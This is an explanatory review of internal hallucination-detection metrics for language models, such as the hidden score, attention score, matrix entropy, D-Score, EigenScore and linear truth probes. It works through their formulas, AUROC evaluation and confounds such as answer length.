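# Can a single internal metric reliably detect hallucinations in language models?

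## What is a hallucination, and what is a single internal metric?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Their prose is fluent even when its content is wrong. A hallucination is a model output containing at least one claim that is false or not supported by the source text given to the model. Researchers have proposed many ways to detect hallucinations automatically. One of the least computationally demanding is to calculate a single number from the model's internal activity and treat a high value as a warning.

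Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a simple example of a hallucination in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly released model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

An answer's wording gives a reader little help in telling whether it is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested 142 factual questions on five open-weight models, whose internals anyone can download and inspect. They asked each question twice, once in full and once with a key detail missing. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might".

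How often models hallucinate depends partly on how one counts. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual recall, two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined. A model that got 80 of 100 questions right, got 5 wrong and declined 15 would therefore have a rate of 25%, although it answered only 5% of the questions wrongly. The very small LFM3-1.7B ranks third, at 8%, so a low rate does not require much knowledge.

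### False claims and unsupported claims

The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) divides hallucinations into factuality hallucinations, which conflict with known facts about the world, and faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the prompt or the material in it. A true answer can still be a faithfulness hallucination. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied text gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, and the model answers 1998, which is correct but not supported by the text.

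Some researchers prefer a narrower definition. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) counts an output as hallucinated only if it is inconsistent with the model's training data or its input. In its example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. By late 2024 that answer was false, since Paris had hosted the Games, but it was consistent with the training data. *HalluLens* therefore calls it a failure of factuality, not a hallucination. It is a hallucination under the broader definition, which *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) also adopts.

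The choice determines which answers a detector should flag. *D-Score* (Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same claim can receive different labels under different test protocols, and limits its own method to errors that leave some trace inside the model. A model that learned the correct founding year in training may process "1998" much as it processes any other true statement, even if the supplied document contradicts it. An internal metric would then have little to detect.

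### What happens inside a model

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as adding something to every token's vector. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state.

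In each layer, attention heads first move information between tokens. For every token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, and mixes in information from them in proportion to those weights. A second component then processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

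Pesaranghader and Li illustrate these token probabilities with the sentence "The Bank of Canada is expected to ___ interest rates". If the model gives "raise" a probability of 0.6, "cut" 0.3 and "hold" 0.1, the entropy, a standard measure of how spread out probabilities are, is about 0.90. If one word had a probability of 0.9, the entropy would be about 0.4. Token probabilities, the text of the answer and the agreement between repeated answers are all output-side signals, meaning evidence available without hidden states.

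The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), which follows the widely used LLaMA design, has 32 layers, each with a hidden state of 4,096 numbers per token. A 100-token answer therefore has about 13 million hidden-state values, many of which concern grammar, topic and style. An internal metric reduces hidden states or attention weights to one number per answer.

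Computing an internal metric requires access to the model's internals, which companies selling closed models don't usually provide. Most of the evidence therefore comes from open-weight models with up to about 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and it may not apply to the leading commercial systems.

Researchers also often give the model a question with a finished answer, instead of having it generate one, and compute the metric from the hidden states recorded as it processes both. This procedure is called teacher forcing. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) used it because people had already labelled a fixed set of answers, and those labels would not have applied to new answers. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues, 2025)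 used it to plant errors in otherwise correct answers. This second design assumes that a planted error affects the hidden states in much the same way as an error the model makes by itself.

### Three kinds of metric

Fixed-formula metrics need one pass through the model and no training on labelled answers. Most of them measure how widely the hidden states spread out or how attention is distributed. The D-Score of Raimondi and colleagues, for instance, counts the directions in which the hidden states vary substantially and flags the text if the count is too high. Although the formula is fixed, someone still needs labelled examples to choose the layer, the tolerance and the cut-off. Raimondi and colleagues report results from the best-performing layer for each model, and they acknowledge that anyone using the detector in practice would have to choose a layer beforehand.

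A linear probe learns its formula from labelled answers. If a hidden state consists of the numbers h₁ to hₙ, the probe's score is w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ, where the weights w are learned in training. The weights define a direction, and the score measures how far the hidden state lies along it. Training can require very little data. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) calibrates a direction on 50 examples, after which each new answer requires only one pass and one such sum.

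The remaining metrics compare several answers to the same question. In an example from Pesaranghader and Li, a model produces five responses about a bank's quarterly profit; four confirm an increase and one contradicts it. The entropy over the two groups is about 0.50, and it would be 0 if all five agreed. Such a score would probably have caught the birthday error, since the three dates differed. It would miss the error if the model gave the same wrong date every time, a weakness that Pesaranghader and Li stress. Scores that compare only the text of the answers are output-side signals, while those that compare the hidden states behind the answers, such as INSIDE, are internal metrics. Both kinds take more computation because the model must generate several answers instead of one.

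A few methods fall between these groups. Some of the 46 scores that Agnimo and colleagues tested measure how far a new answer lies from a statistical profile of typical hidden states, built from a separate dataset. Building the profile requires fitting to data, but it doesn't involve learning the difference between right and wrong answers.

The phrase "single metric" is therefore ambiguous. It could refer to a ready-made formula or to a probe with 4,096 learned weights, since both output one number. The two could easily differ in how reliably they detect hallucinations. A formula works only if hallucination happens to affect the quantity its designer chose. A probe can learn any difference in its training examples, including one that has nothing to do with truth.

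### How researchers score a detector

Researchers can grade any of these metrics the same way. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark covering 16 detection methods, has each method give every response a single score, where higher means riskier, and compares the methods mainly by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

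Suppose a metric scores six answers like this:

| Answer | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | hallucinated |
| B | 0.8 | correct |
| C | 0.7 | hallucinated |
| D | 0.5 | hallucinated |
| E | 0.4 | correct |
| F | 0.2 | correct |

Three hallucinated answers (A, C and D) and three correct answers (B, E and F) make nine possible pairs. A scores higher than all three correct answers, while C and D each score higher than E and F but lower than B. The hallucinated answer has the higher score in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78.

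Published AUROCs can be read the same way. When Sadi and colleagues used hedging to separate wrong answers from right ones, the AUROC was 0.56, barely better than chance. The direction in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* reached 0.693 on multiple-choice science questions with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, so it ordered about 69 pairs in 100 correctly. Different kinds of metric can also score very differently on the same test. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), the best probe beat the best sampling-based score by at least 0.367 in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, and no sampling-based score got above 0.55. The paper attributes the low sampling scores to its evaluation protocol, so the gap is weak evidence against sampling in general.

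AUROC measures ranking, but a working detector also needs a threshold, the score above which it flags an answer. Recall is the share of hallucinated answers it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers it flags. With a threshold of 0.85, the detector flags only A in the table, so recall is one in three and there are no false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 catches all three hallucinations but adds a false alarm on B. *HalluScan* (2026) also reports precision, the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated. Precision depends on how common hallucinations are.

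A metric with a respectable AUROC can still have poor recall when false alarms must be rare. On a set of texts annotated for factual errors, the D-Score reached an AUROC of 0.67 with Llama-3-8B. At a threshold that wrongly flagged about 5% of the accurate texts, it caught 18% of the hallucinated ones.

### What a reliable metric has to do

A reliable metric should respond to error itself, not to something that tends to accompany error, such as length. Longer answers have more room for at least one bad claim. Agnimo and colleagues tested the effect of length on RAGTruth, a benchmark of model answers based on supplied documents, in which people marked the unsupported passages. For Llama-2-13B, the hallucination rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of answers to 85% in the longest fifth. Counting tokens gave an AUROC of 0.75, higher than every uncertainty score they tried on that model.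 The best of those scores, a formula based on attention, reached 0.69. Among answers of similar length, the token count was barely better than chance (0.54 to 0.57), while the attention formula ranged from 0.50 to 0.77. A metric that has not been tested on answers of similar length may mostly be measuring length, with more computation than counting tokens requires.

A metric can also respond to relevance instead of truth. Yeats and colleagues gave Llama 3.1-8B responses that correctly answered a different question from the one in the prompt. A closely related attention formula detected these with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.60 for responses with the most seriously wrong answers. Users would want to know about off-topic replies, even when every sentence is true, as it was here.

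The signal also has to hold across subjects and models. Agnimo and colleagues ranked 46 scores from best to worst and compared the rankings across tasks and models. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the average agreement was only 0.09 to 0.13 when they kept the model and changed the task, and 0.30 to 0.71 when they kept the task and changed the model. Knowing which score is best on one task therefore helps little in predicting which will be best on another.

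Even a metric that ranks well within every subject may not work at a fixed threshold. If we add six answers from another subject to the six in the table, with the same labels and every score 1 higher, the AUROC within each subject is still 0.78. But the threshold of 0.45 now flags all six new answers, right or wrong, and the AUROC for all twelve drops to 0.64. Yeats and colleagues saw a similar drop with their attention formula, which scored 0.86 on multiplication, 0.75 on historical dates and 0.65 on counting words, but 0.60 when they pooled the three.

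Finally, an internal metric should add information that token probabilities don't provide, because it needs more access to the model than they do, and they are already computed for every generated answer. The direction in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* beats the probability of the answer on the paper's test, by 0.693 to 0.578. That result doesn't show how much information the direction adds, because a stronger signal may catch the same errors and only a few more, while a weaker one may catch errors that the other misses. Agnimo and colleagues found that three of their best scores ranked the answers in much the same order, despite differing a good deal in construction and in how much computation they need. All three use token probabilities, and the simplest is the probability of the whole answer.

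## What do the ready-made formulas compute?

Most fixed-formula metrics are based on the expectation that a well-supported text produces hidden states that stay close to a few directions, while a text with false or invented claims produces more scattered ones. *Integrating Local and Global Entropy for Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs* (Medina, Isufaj and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for the birth year of someone it has little information about. The model may write a confident four-digit number while its hidden states move between loosely related concepts.

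### Measuring scatter

At a chosen layer, a text of T tokens has T hidden states, each a list of d numbers. They form a matrix with one row per token. Its singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, measure how strongly the hidden states extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If every hidden state lay along one line through the origin, only σ₁ would be above zero. If they all had the same length and were at right angles to each other, the singular values would all be equal.

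Programs often work with the Gram matrix instead, a T-by-T table of the dot products between every pair of hidden states. Its eigenvalues, written λ, are the squares of the original matrix's singular values. The Gram matrix is usually much smaller than the original, because a text might have a few hundred tokens while each hidden state has thousands of numbers.

A three-token text with singular values 10, 4 and 1 has eigenvalues 100, 16 and 1, so its first direction accounts for 100 of 117, or 85% of the total. A four-token text with singular values 10, 6, 3 and 1 has eigenvalues 100, 36, 9 and 1, and its first direction accounts for 68%. The second text is more scattered, and the hidden score, matrix entropy and D-Score are three ways to measure that scatter.

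### The hidden score

The hidden score dates from 2024, when Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues introduced it in *LLM-Check*. It is the average logarithm of the eigenvalues:

hidden score = (ln λ₁ + ln λ₂ + … + ln λ_T) / T

The sum in brackets equals the logarithm of the Gram matrix's determinant. That determinant is the squared volume of a box with the hidden states as its edges. Hidden states that point in different directions enclose a larger volume than hidden states that nearly coincide. The three-token text scores (ln 100 + ln 16 + ln 1) / 3, or about 2.46, and the four-token text scores about 2.60.

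Because of the logarithm, very weak directions can change the score a lot. If the smallest singular value of the three-token text were 0.1 instead of 1, the score would drop from 2.46 to 0.92, although that direction accounts for less than 1% of the total in either case. The score also rises with the overall size of the hidden states, and doubling all of them adds about 1.39.

Sriramanan and colleagues first tested the score on FAVA-Annotation, a set of model-written passages in which people marked several types of error. They ran 167 passages with hallucinations and 167 without through three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using teacher forcing. The AUROC was 0.58 with Llama-2-7B, 0.57 with Llama-3-8B and 0.58 with Vicuna-7B. An output-side signal, the highest average entropy of the token probabilities in any short stretch of text, reached 0.57 with Llama-2-7B and 0.55 with Vicuna-7B.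 With so few passages, an AUROC near 0.6 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.06, so this test doesn't establish that the hidden score is better. The hidden score also had an advantage because its reported figures are the best over all layers, while the output-side signal has no layer to choose.

The hidden score's results varied by type of error. It reached 0.81 on 120 passages chosen to test for invented statements, but 0.59 on 50 passages testing for wrong relations between things. When Llama-2-7B read RAGTruth's summaries, the score reached 0.54 on the model's own summaries and between 0.54 and 0.62 on those of four other models.

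Computing the score for all 32 layers of Llama-2-7B took 2.72 seconds per passage on one graphics card, which is slow for a method that generates no text. Most of that time goes into finding the singular values.

### The attention score

Sriramanan and colleagues applied the same idea to attention, where the calculation is much simpler. An attention head's weights form a T-by-T table. A token can only attend to itself and earlier tokens, so every entry above the diagonal is zero, and the determinant is just the product of the diagonal entries. Each diagonal entry is the weight a token gives to itself. The attention score is the average of the logarithms of these weights over all tokens and all heads in a layer:

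attention score = average of ln(weight a token gives itself)

The weights are between 0 and 1, so the score is negative, and a value closer to zero means that tokens attend more to themselves. Sriramanan and colleagues treat higher scores as a sign of hallucination. Their example is two versions of an article about a television programme, written from the same reference documents. The correct version calls the programme *The Ballad of Big Al*, and the wrong one calls it *The Song of Big Al*. The average over the title's tokens is −5.85 in the correct version and −5.42 in the wrong one, which correspond to a token typically giving itself about 0.29% and 0.44% of its attention.

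The attention score doesn't require singular values, and computing it for all 32 layers took 0.22 seconds per passage. It also did better than the hidden score on FAVA-Annotation, with AUROCs of 0.72, 0.68 and 0.72 for the same three models. But its accuracy varied more from layer to layer, so choosing the best layer may have helped it more. The advantage disappeared on RAGTruth, where both scores had an AUROC of 0.54 for Llama-2-7B on its own summaries.

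Sriramanan and colleagues also tested passages into which a model had deliberately inserted errors, and supplied the reference documents. With Llama-2-7B, the attention score reached 0.70, the hidden score 0.51, and the entropy of the token probabilities over the most uncertain stretch of text 0.77.

The attention score depends on length even though it is averaged over tokens. Each token's attention weights must add up to 1, and a later token's weights are spread over more tokens. If the weights were spread equally, the score would be −3.64 for a text of 100 tokens and −4.32 for one of 200. Real attention isn't uniform, but in this simple case a longer text looks safer even if its content is no better. The formula covers the prompt and answer together, so the prompt's length also affects the score.

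### Matrix entropy

Matrix entropy uses the same eigenvalues as the hidden score but first turns them into shares of the total. If qᵢ is λᵢ divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues, then:

matrix entropy = −(q₁ ln q₁ + q₂ ln q₂ + … + q_T ln q_T)

This is the entropy formula that researchers apply to token probabilities, with directions in place of tokens. The three-token text has shares of 0.855, 0.137 and 0.009, which give an entropy of about 0.45 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The four-token text has an entropy of about 0.81 nats. Very weak directions add little to the entropy, and multiplying all the hidden states by the same number doesn't change it.

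*Layer by Layer* (2025) used matrix entropy to study how strongly different layers compress their input, a question not directly related to hallucination. Yeats and colleagues then tested matrix entropy as a detector. Using the best layer for each task, it had an AUROC of 0.92 on multiplication, 0.56 on historical dates and 0.53 on counting words for the largest errors they planted. Their correct and incorrect responses differed only in the number given as the answer, so length can't explain much of the 0.92.

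Medina and colleagues use a variant called order-2 entropy, the negative logarithm of the sum of the squared shares. It takes less computation because a program can calculate it from the entries of the Gram matrix, without finding the eigenvalues. They average it over all layers and use it to amplify a score calculated from the token probabilities. They don't report how well the entropy detects errors on its own, so their results are evidence only about the combined score.

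### The D-Score

The D-Score, which Raimondi and colleagues proposed in July 2026, is the number of singular values σᵢ for which σ₁/σᵢ is at most τ, a tolerance the user chooses. (The paper's introduction reverses this inequality, but its formal definition and its interpretation of the score both require "at most".) With τ = 5 and σ₁ = 10, the cut-off is 10/5 = 2. The three-token text has two singular values above the cut-off (10 and 4), so its D-Score is 2. The four-token text has three (10, 6 and 3), so its D-Score is 3.

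Like matrix entropy, the D-Score doesn't change when all the hidden states are multiplied by the same factor. It is less gradual, because it counts every singular value above the cut-off equally and ignores the rest. A program can therefore save computation by finding the singular values in descending order and stopping at the first one below the cut-off.

Raimondi and colleagues give a mathematical reason why hallucinations might raise the D-Score. They treat the matrix of hidden states as the sum of a coherent part, S, which represents what the text asserts, and a conflict part, C, which carries any trace of counter-evidence, uncertainty or missing support. They assume that the singular directions of C are orthogonal (at right angles) to those of S, so the singular values of S + C are those of S and C combined. They also assume that C's largest singular value is no greater than S's, so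 the cut-off doesn't change. If C has q singular values at or above the cut-off, the D-Score rises by q. For example, if S has singular values 10, 4 and 1, and C has just one, equal to 3, the combined values are 10, 4, 3 and 1, and the D-Score rises from 2 to 3.

The orthogonality assumption requires C to point in different directions from S and also to have a pattern of strengths across the tokens that is orthogonal to every such pattern in S. A text of T tokens allows at most T mutually orthogonal patterns, so if S already has T non-zero singular values, there can be no conflict part. The example therefore needs a text of at least four tokens.

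When the assumption fails, a conflict can even lower the score. If C adds 10 to the largest singular value of the four-token text, the list becomes 20, 6, 3 and 1. The cut-off rises from 2 to 4, and the D-Score falls from 3 to 2. Raimondi and colleagues describe the assumption as idealised and present their result as one way the score could rise. The result also isn't specific to conflict, because an orthogonal component representing a change of subject would raise the score in the same way.

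They tested the score on FAVA-Annotation with the same three models that Sriramanan and colleagues had used. Their comparison included the hidden score and left out the attention score, for which *LLM-Check* had already published higher AUROCs on this dataset:

| Metric | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden score | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| D-Score | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
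| Attention score | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The D-Score did better than the hidden score with every model, but the attention score did better than both. All nine figures come from the best layer for each model. For Llama-3-8B, Raimondi and colleagues show that many nearby combinations of layer and tolerance give similar results. This makes it less likely that the result came from a lucky choice of settings, although they checked this on the same passages.

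On RAGTruth's summaries, the D-Score reached 0.57, 0.62 and 0.60, compared with 0.54, 0.55 and 0.52 for the hidden score. But in Raimondi and colleagues' table, with Llama-3-8B at a false-alarm rate of about 5%, the hidden score caught 15.8% of the hallucinated summaries and the D-Score caught 12.9%. This contradicts their statement that the D-Score improved every measure for every model.

### Longer texts can score higher

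The two texts in the example differ in length, and that alone could account for their scores. The four-token text could be the three-token text plus one token at the end. Adding a token doesn't change the earlier hidden states, because tokens attend only backwards, and it never lowers any singular value. The two lists of singular values are compatible with this. The new token's hidden state would have a squared length of 146 − 117 = 29, below the average of 39 for the first three, so it needn't be unusual in size.

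| Metric | Three tokens | Four tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values | 10, 4, 1 | 10, 6, 3, 1 |
| D-Score (τ = 5) | 2 | 3 |
| Matrix entropy | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Hidden score | 2.46 | 2.60 |

All three scores rise, whether or not the extra token makes the text false. A token that mostly repeats the dominant direction, however, could raise σ₁ and lower the D-Score. But the upper limits on the D-Score (T) and matrix entropy (ln T) increase with the length of the text.

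The hidden score has no such ceiling, because Sriramanan and colleagues divide by the number of tokens to remove the explicit dependence on length. If all the hidden states had the same length and were at right angles to each other, the score would be the same for 10 tokens as for 1,000. In the example it still rises, because the new token adds more than the current average. Each token adds the logarithm of the squared distance between its hidden state and the closest combination of the earlier ones, which is about 3.01 for the new token. In a long text, later tokens may resemble combinations of earlier ones more closely, and the score could then fall with length. *LLM-Check* compares passages of similar length only in one illustrated pair with equal token counts.

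Medina and colleagues correct their entropy by dividing it by ln T or by 1 + ln T (the paper gives both). Dividing the ordinary matrix entropies in the example by ln T gives 0.41 and 0.58, so the longer text still scores higher. Removing the correction barely changed the average AUROC of their combined score over 18 pairings of model and dataset, which went from 0.676 to 0.674. But most of that combined score comes from token probabilities, so the result is weak evidence of how length affects the entropy itself.

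The D-Score has no correction for length. Raimondi and colleagues acknowledge that long or varied texts could raise it, and they recommend that future work report results for texts of similar length. The omission matters most for RAGTruth, where Agnimo and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.75 on one model's answers just by counting tokens. That is higher than any AUROC Raimondi and colleagues report for the D-Score on either full dataset. The two studies used different sets of answers, so this comparison doesn't prove that the D-Score measures length, but the results don't rule it out.

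### EigenScore: scatter between answers

EigenScore is older than the hidden score and has almost the same formula. In *INSIDE*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) had the model answer each question ten times and took the hidden state of each answer's last token at the middle layer. They then computed a ten-by-ten matrix of the similarities between these hidden states. EigenScore is the average logarithm of the matrix's eigenvalues. Ten identical answers would give eigenvalues of zero, which have no logarithm, so Chen and colleagues first add 0.001 to each eigenvalue.

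When the answers agree, one eigenvalue is large and the rest are close to 0.001. When they differ, more eigenvalues are large and the score rises. One test question asked where the body best absorbs iron, and LLaMA-7B's ten answers included the liver, the small intestine and fatty tissue. The score was −1.40, above the threshold of −1.74, so EigenScore flagged the answer. (The printed scores use base-10 logarithms.) The model's main answer, "in the small intestine", was labelled a hallucination because the reference answer was the duodenum. The duodenum is the first part of the small intestine, so this label is doubtful.

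Two other questions show that the score can't distinguish a correct answer from a wrong one when the model gives the same answer every time. When asked for the title of the princes who chose the Holy Roman Emperor, the model always gave the correct answer, "electors". When asked which team had won the most Stanley Cups, it always named the Detroit Red Wings, although the answer is the Montreal Canadiens. Both sets of answers scored −2.63.

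Chen and colleagues tested EigenScore on four question-answering datasets. They counted an answer as correct if a separate model judged it similar enough to the reference answer. With LLaMA-7B, EigenScore's AUROC was 0.804 on CoQA, 0.815 on SQuAD and 0.765 on Natural Questions. Comparing the wording of the ten answers, which needs no hidden states, gave 0.748, 0.749 and 0.738 on the same datasets. On TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words long, the average token probability scored slightly higher than EigenScore (0.836 versus 0.827).

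These results depend on how answers are labeled. On CoQA, EigenScore's AUROC was 0.804 when an answer needed a similarity of 0.9 to count as correct, and 0.759 when it needed only 0.7. The results also can't be compared directly with those on FAVA-Annotation, where people marked the errors in whole passages.

Calculating the score takes about 0.06 seconds per question, so nearly all the extra time is spent generating the answers. In a test on Natural Questions, accuracy improved as the number of answers increased to about 15, then levelled off.

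The size of the matrix depends on the number of answers, so longer answers don't add eigenvalues as they do with the hidden score. Length could still have an indirect effect, since long answers can vary in more ways than short ones, including in how they end. Chen and colleagues varied the number of answers, the layer, the labels and the sampling settings, but didn't compare answers of similar length.

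### The cosine distance between layers

The metrics so far compare tokens or answers with each other at one layer. Dasgupta, Nath and colleagues (2025) suggest in *HalluShift* that hallucinations disturb the way a token's hidden state changes from layer to layer, so they measure that change. One of their measures is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity. If a two-number hidden state changed from (3, 4) to (4, 3), the similarity would be 24/25 = 0.96 and the distance 0.04.

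The cosine distance measures how far the layers' additions turn a token's hidden state. An addition that only makes the vector longer doesn't change the distance. Dasgupta and colleagues compare layers that are two apart and average the result over all tokens. They do this at many depths, for both hidden states and attention, which gives them a list of numbers rather than one.

HalluShift turns the list into a score with a small neural network trained on labelled answers, which makes it a trained detector rather than a fixed-formula metric. With only the cosine measurements as input, the network reached an AUROC of 0.81 on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. It reached 0.90 with the full set of inputs, which adds a second measure of change between layers and several statistics on token probabilities. Both figures are for LLaMA-2-7B, with three quarters of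 the questions used for training and the rest for testing. Dasgupta and colleagues don't report how well a single cosine distance works without the network, so their 0.81 isn't directly comparable to the D-Score's 0.67, which comes from a ready-made formula.

Once the answers have been generated, training the network takes 60 to 90 seconds on one graphics card and doesn't require repeated answers. Averaging over tokens keeps the cosine measurements from growing simply because an answer is longer. Length can affect the full detector more directly, because one of its inputs is the number of low-probability tokens, which tends to be higher in longer answers. Dasgupta and colleagues capped answers at 64 tokens, which limits the effect, but they didn't test how much of the detector's accuracy came from length.

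## Can one learned direction separate true answers from false ones?

A linear probe, which learns its weights from labelled answers, is often far more accurate than the ready-made formulas on answers similar to its training examples. But a high AUROC doesn't show that the probe has found falsehood itself. Even if it has, the model may not use that information when it generates text.

### SAPLMA

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) introduced an early detector of this kind, SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They compiled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, mostly by filling in templates from tables. For example, they made "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" false by taking the number from another element's row. They ran each statement through a language model and recorded the hidden state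 at the statement's last token. They then trained a classifier on the hidden states from five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed by memorising facts about the test topic.

About half the statements were false, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. At the best layer, SAPLMA was right 71% of the time with OPT-6.7B and 83% with Llama-2-7B. Its accuracy with Llama-2-7B ranged from 92% on cities to 69% on chemical elements. OPT-6.7B averaged 54% accuracy when asked directly whether a statement was true, with a few examples in the prompt.

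The SAPLMA classifier was also less sensitive to wording than the probability the language model assigned to a sentence. OPT-6.7B gave "Humans don't need water" a probability about 400,000 times that of "H2O is water, which is essential for humans", partly because the false sentence is shorter. SAPLMA gave the false sentence a 0.03 probability of being true and the true sentence 0.90.

SAPLMA was less accurate on statements that the model had generated itself. Azaria and Mitchell had OPT-6.7B generate 245 factual statements, which three people then checked. SAPLMA's accuracy was between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer. It classified about 70% of the statements as true, but the human judges accepted only 49%. When Azaria and Mitchell used some of these statements to reset the threshold, it rose from 0.5 to between 0.81 and 0.91, and accuracy on the rest rose to between 65% and 71%.

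SAPLMA's classifier is a small neural network with three hidden layers. It can learn curved boundaries between true and false statements, so it isn't strictly a linear probe, which can learn only a flat boundary. Later papers sometimes describe SAPLMA as a linear probe anyway.

### How a linear probe learns its direction

The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract the average hidden state of correct answers from the average hidden state of hallucinated ones. Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers, and the correct answers averaged (1, 3) and the hallucinated ones (3, 5). The difference is (2, 2), so a new answer with hidden state (h₁, h₂) scores 2h₁ + 2h₂. An answer at (4, 1) would score 10, and one at (0, 3) would score 6.

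Logistic regression finds the weights by trial and adjustment instead. It adds a constant b to the weighted sum and converts the result, s, into a probability of hallucination:

probability = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

A score of 0 gives a hallucination probability of 0.5, and a score of 2 gives 0.88. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights and the constant so that hallucinated examples get higher probabilities and correct ones get lower.

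With about 4,000 weights and only a few thousand examples, the program can easily fit chance patterns in the training set. L2 regularisation reduces this by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so a weight becomes large only if it improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty.

### The mean-shift study

In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) compared these methods on three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) and three datasets (TruthfulQA and two sets of conversational replies, HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial). They used teacher forcing, so the models read supplied answers, some correct and some hallucinated. They trained the methods on the last token's hidden state for four fifths of the examples and tested them on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every example had been tested.

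These are the average AUROCs over the nine combinations of model and dataset:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference between the averages | 0.834 |
| The same difference, corrected for covariance | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression with L2 regularisation | 0.952 |
| Logistic regression after removing the difference | 0.499 |

The plain difference scored between 0.80 and 0.87 in every combination, and the regularised probe scored between 0.94 and 0.96. Averaging probes from five layers raised the overall score only to 0.954. In a wider test of 25 models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, scores were generally higher for larger models, and the best single-layer probes scored from about 0.87 to 0.98.

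The ready-made formulas did much worse on the same answers. EigenScore reached 0.565, but it normally compares several generated answers, so a test on supplied ones may not suit it. The *LLM-Check* method scored exactly 0.500, or chance, on all three datasets, which suggests that the adapted version may not have worked as intended.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the hallucination signal is overwhelmingly a "mean shift", meaning that the hidden states of hallucinated answers are distributed like those of correct answers but shifted in one direction. Most of the gap between 0.834 and 0.952 comes from how the hidden states vary within each group, so the gap is largely consistent with a mean shift, even though the regularised probe must be using more than the difference between the averages.

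### Why tilting the direction helps

In the two-number example, suppose that among answers with the same label, the first number has a standard deviation of 4 and the second has a standard deviation of 1. Both averages differ by 2 between the groups, so the second number separates the groups much better. The plain difference weights both numbers equally, so noise in the first obscures much of the separation in the second. If the values follow bell curves and vary independently, the plain difference gives an AUROC of 0.75.

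A better score gives less weight to the noisy number. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a method from 1936, does this with the formula

w = Σ⁻¹δ

where δ is the difference between the averages and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each value varies within the groups and how each pair of values varies together. When the values vary independently, the formula just divides each difference by its variance. The weights become 2/16 and 2/1, or 0.125 and 2, and the AUROC rises to 0.93. Nothing about the answers has changed. The direction has tilted away from the noise.

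Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, recommend the same correction when the new data resemble the training data. However, they warn that the tilted direction may no longer be the one the model uses to represent truth, because it is the direction that best separates true from false in a particular set of examples and so reflects any unrelated variation in those examples.

With real hidden states, the difficulty is estimating Σ. For 4,096 values, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, but the three datasets contain only 4,135 to 20,000 answers. Lee and colleagues used shrinkage, which pulls the estimated matrix towards a simpler one in which all values vary equally and independently. This raised the AUROC from 0.834 to 0.920, closing about 73% of the 0.118 gap.

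The remaining 0.032 could come from hidden states that aren't normally distributed, or from regularisation handling noise better than shrinkage does. It probably doesn't come from a curved boundary, because when Lee and colleagues replaced the regularised probe with a small neural network, the AUROC changed by at most 0.002 in any of the nine combinations.

All of these linear methods, including the one that reached 0.952, compute a single score from a single direction. Lee and colleagues sometimes contrast a "1D" projection with a "full-dimensional" probe, but the two differ in how they choose their weights. For supplied answers from a familiar dataset, one direction can rank about 95 pairs in 100 correctly.

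### Why removing the difference proves little

Lee and colleagues also removed the component along δ from every hidden state and trained a new classifier on the remainder. The AUROC fell to 0.499, which they take as confirmation that the mean shift is necessary for detection. But the result would have been much the same whatever the shape of the signal.

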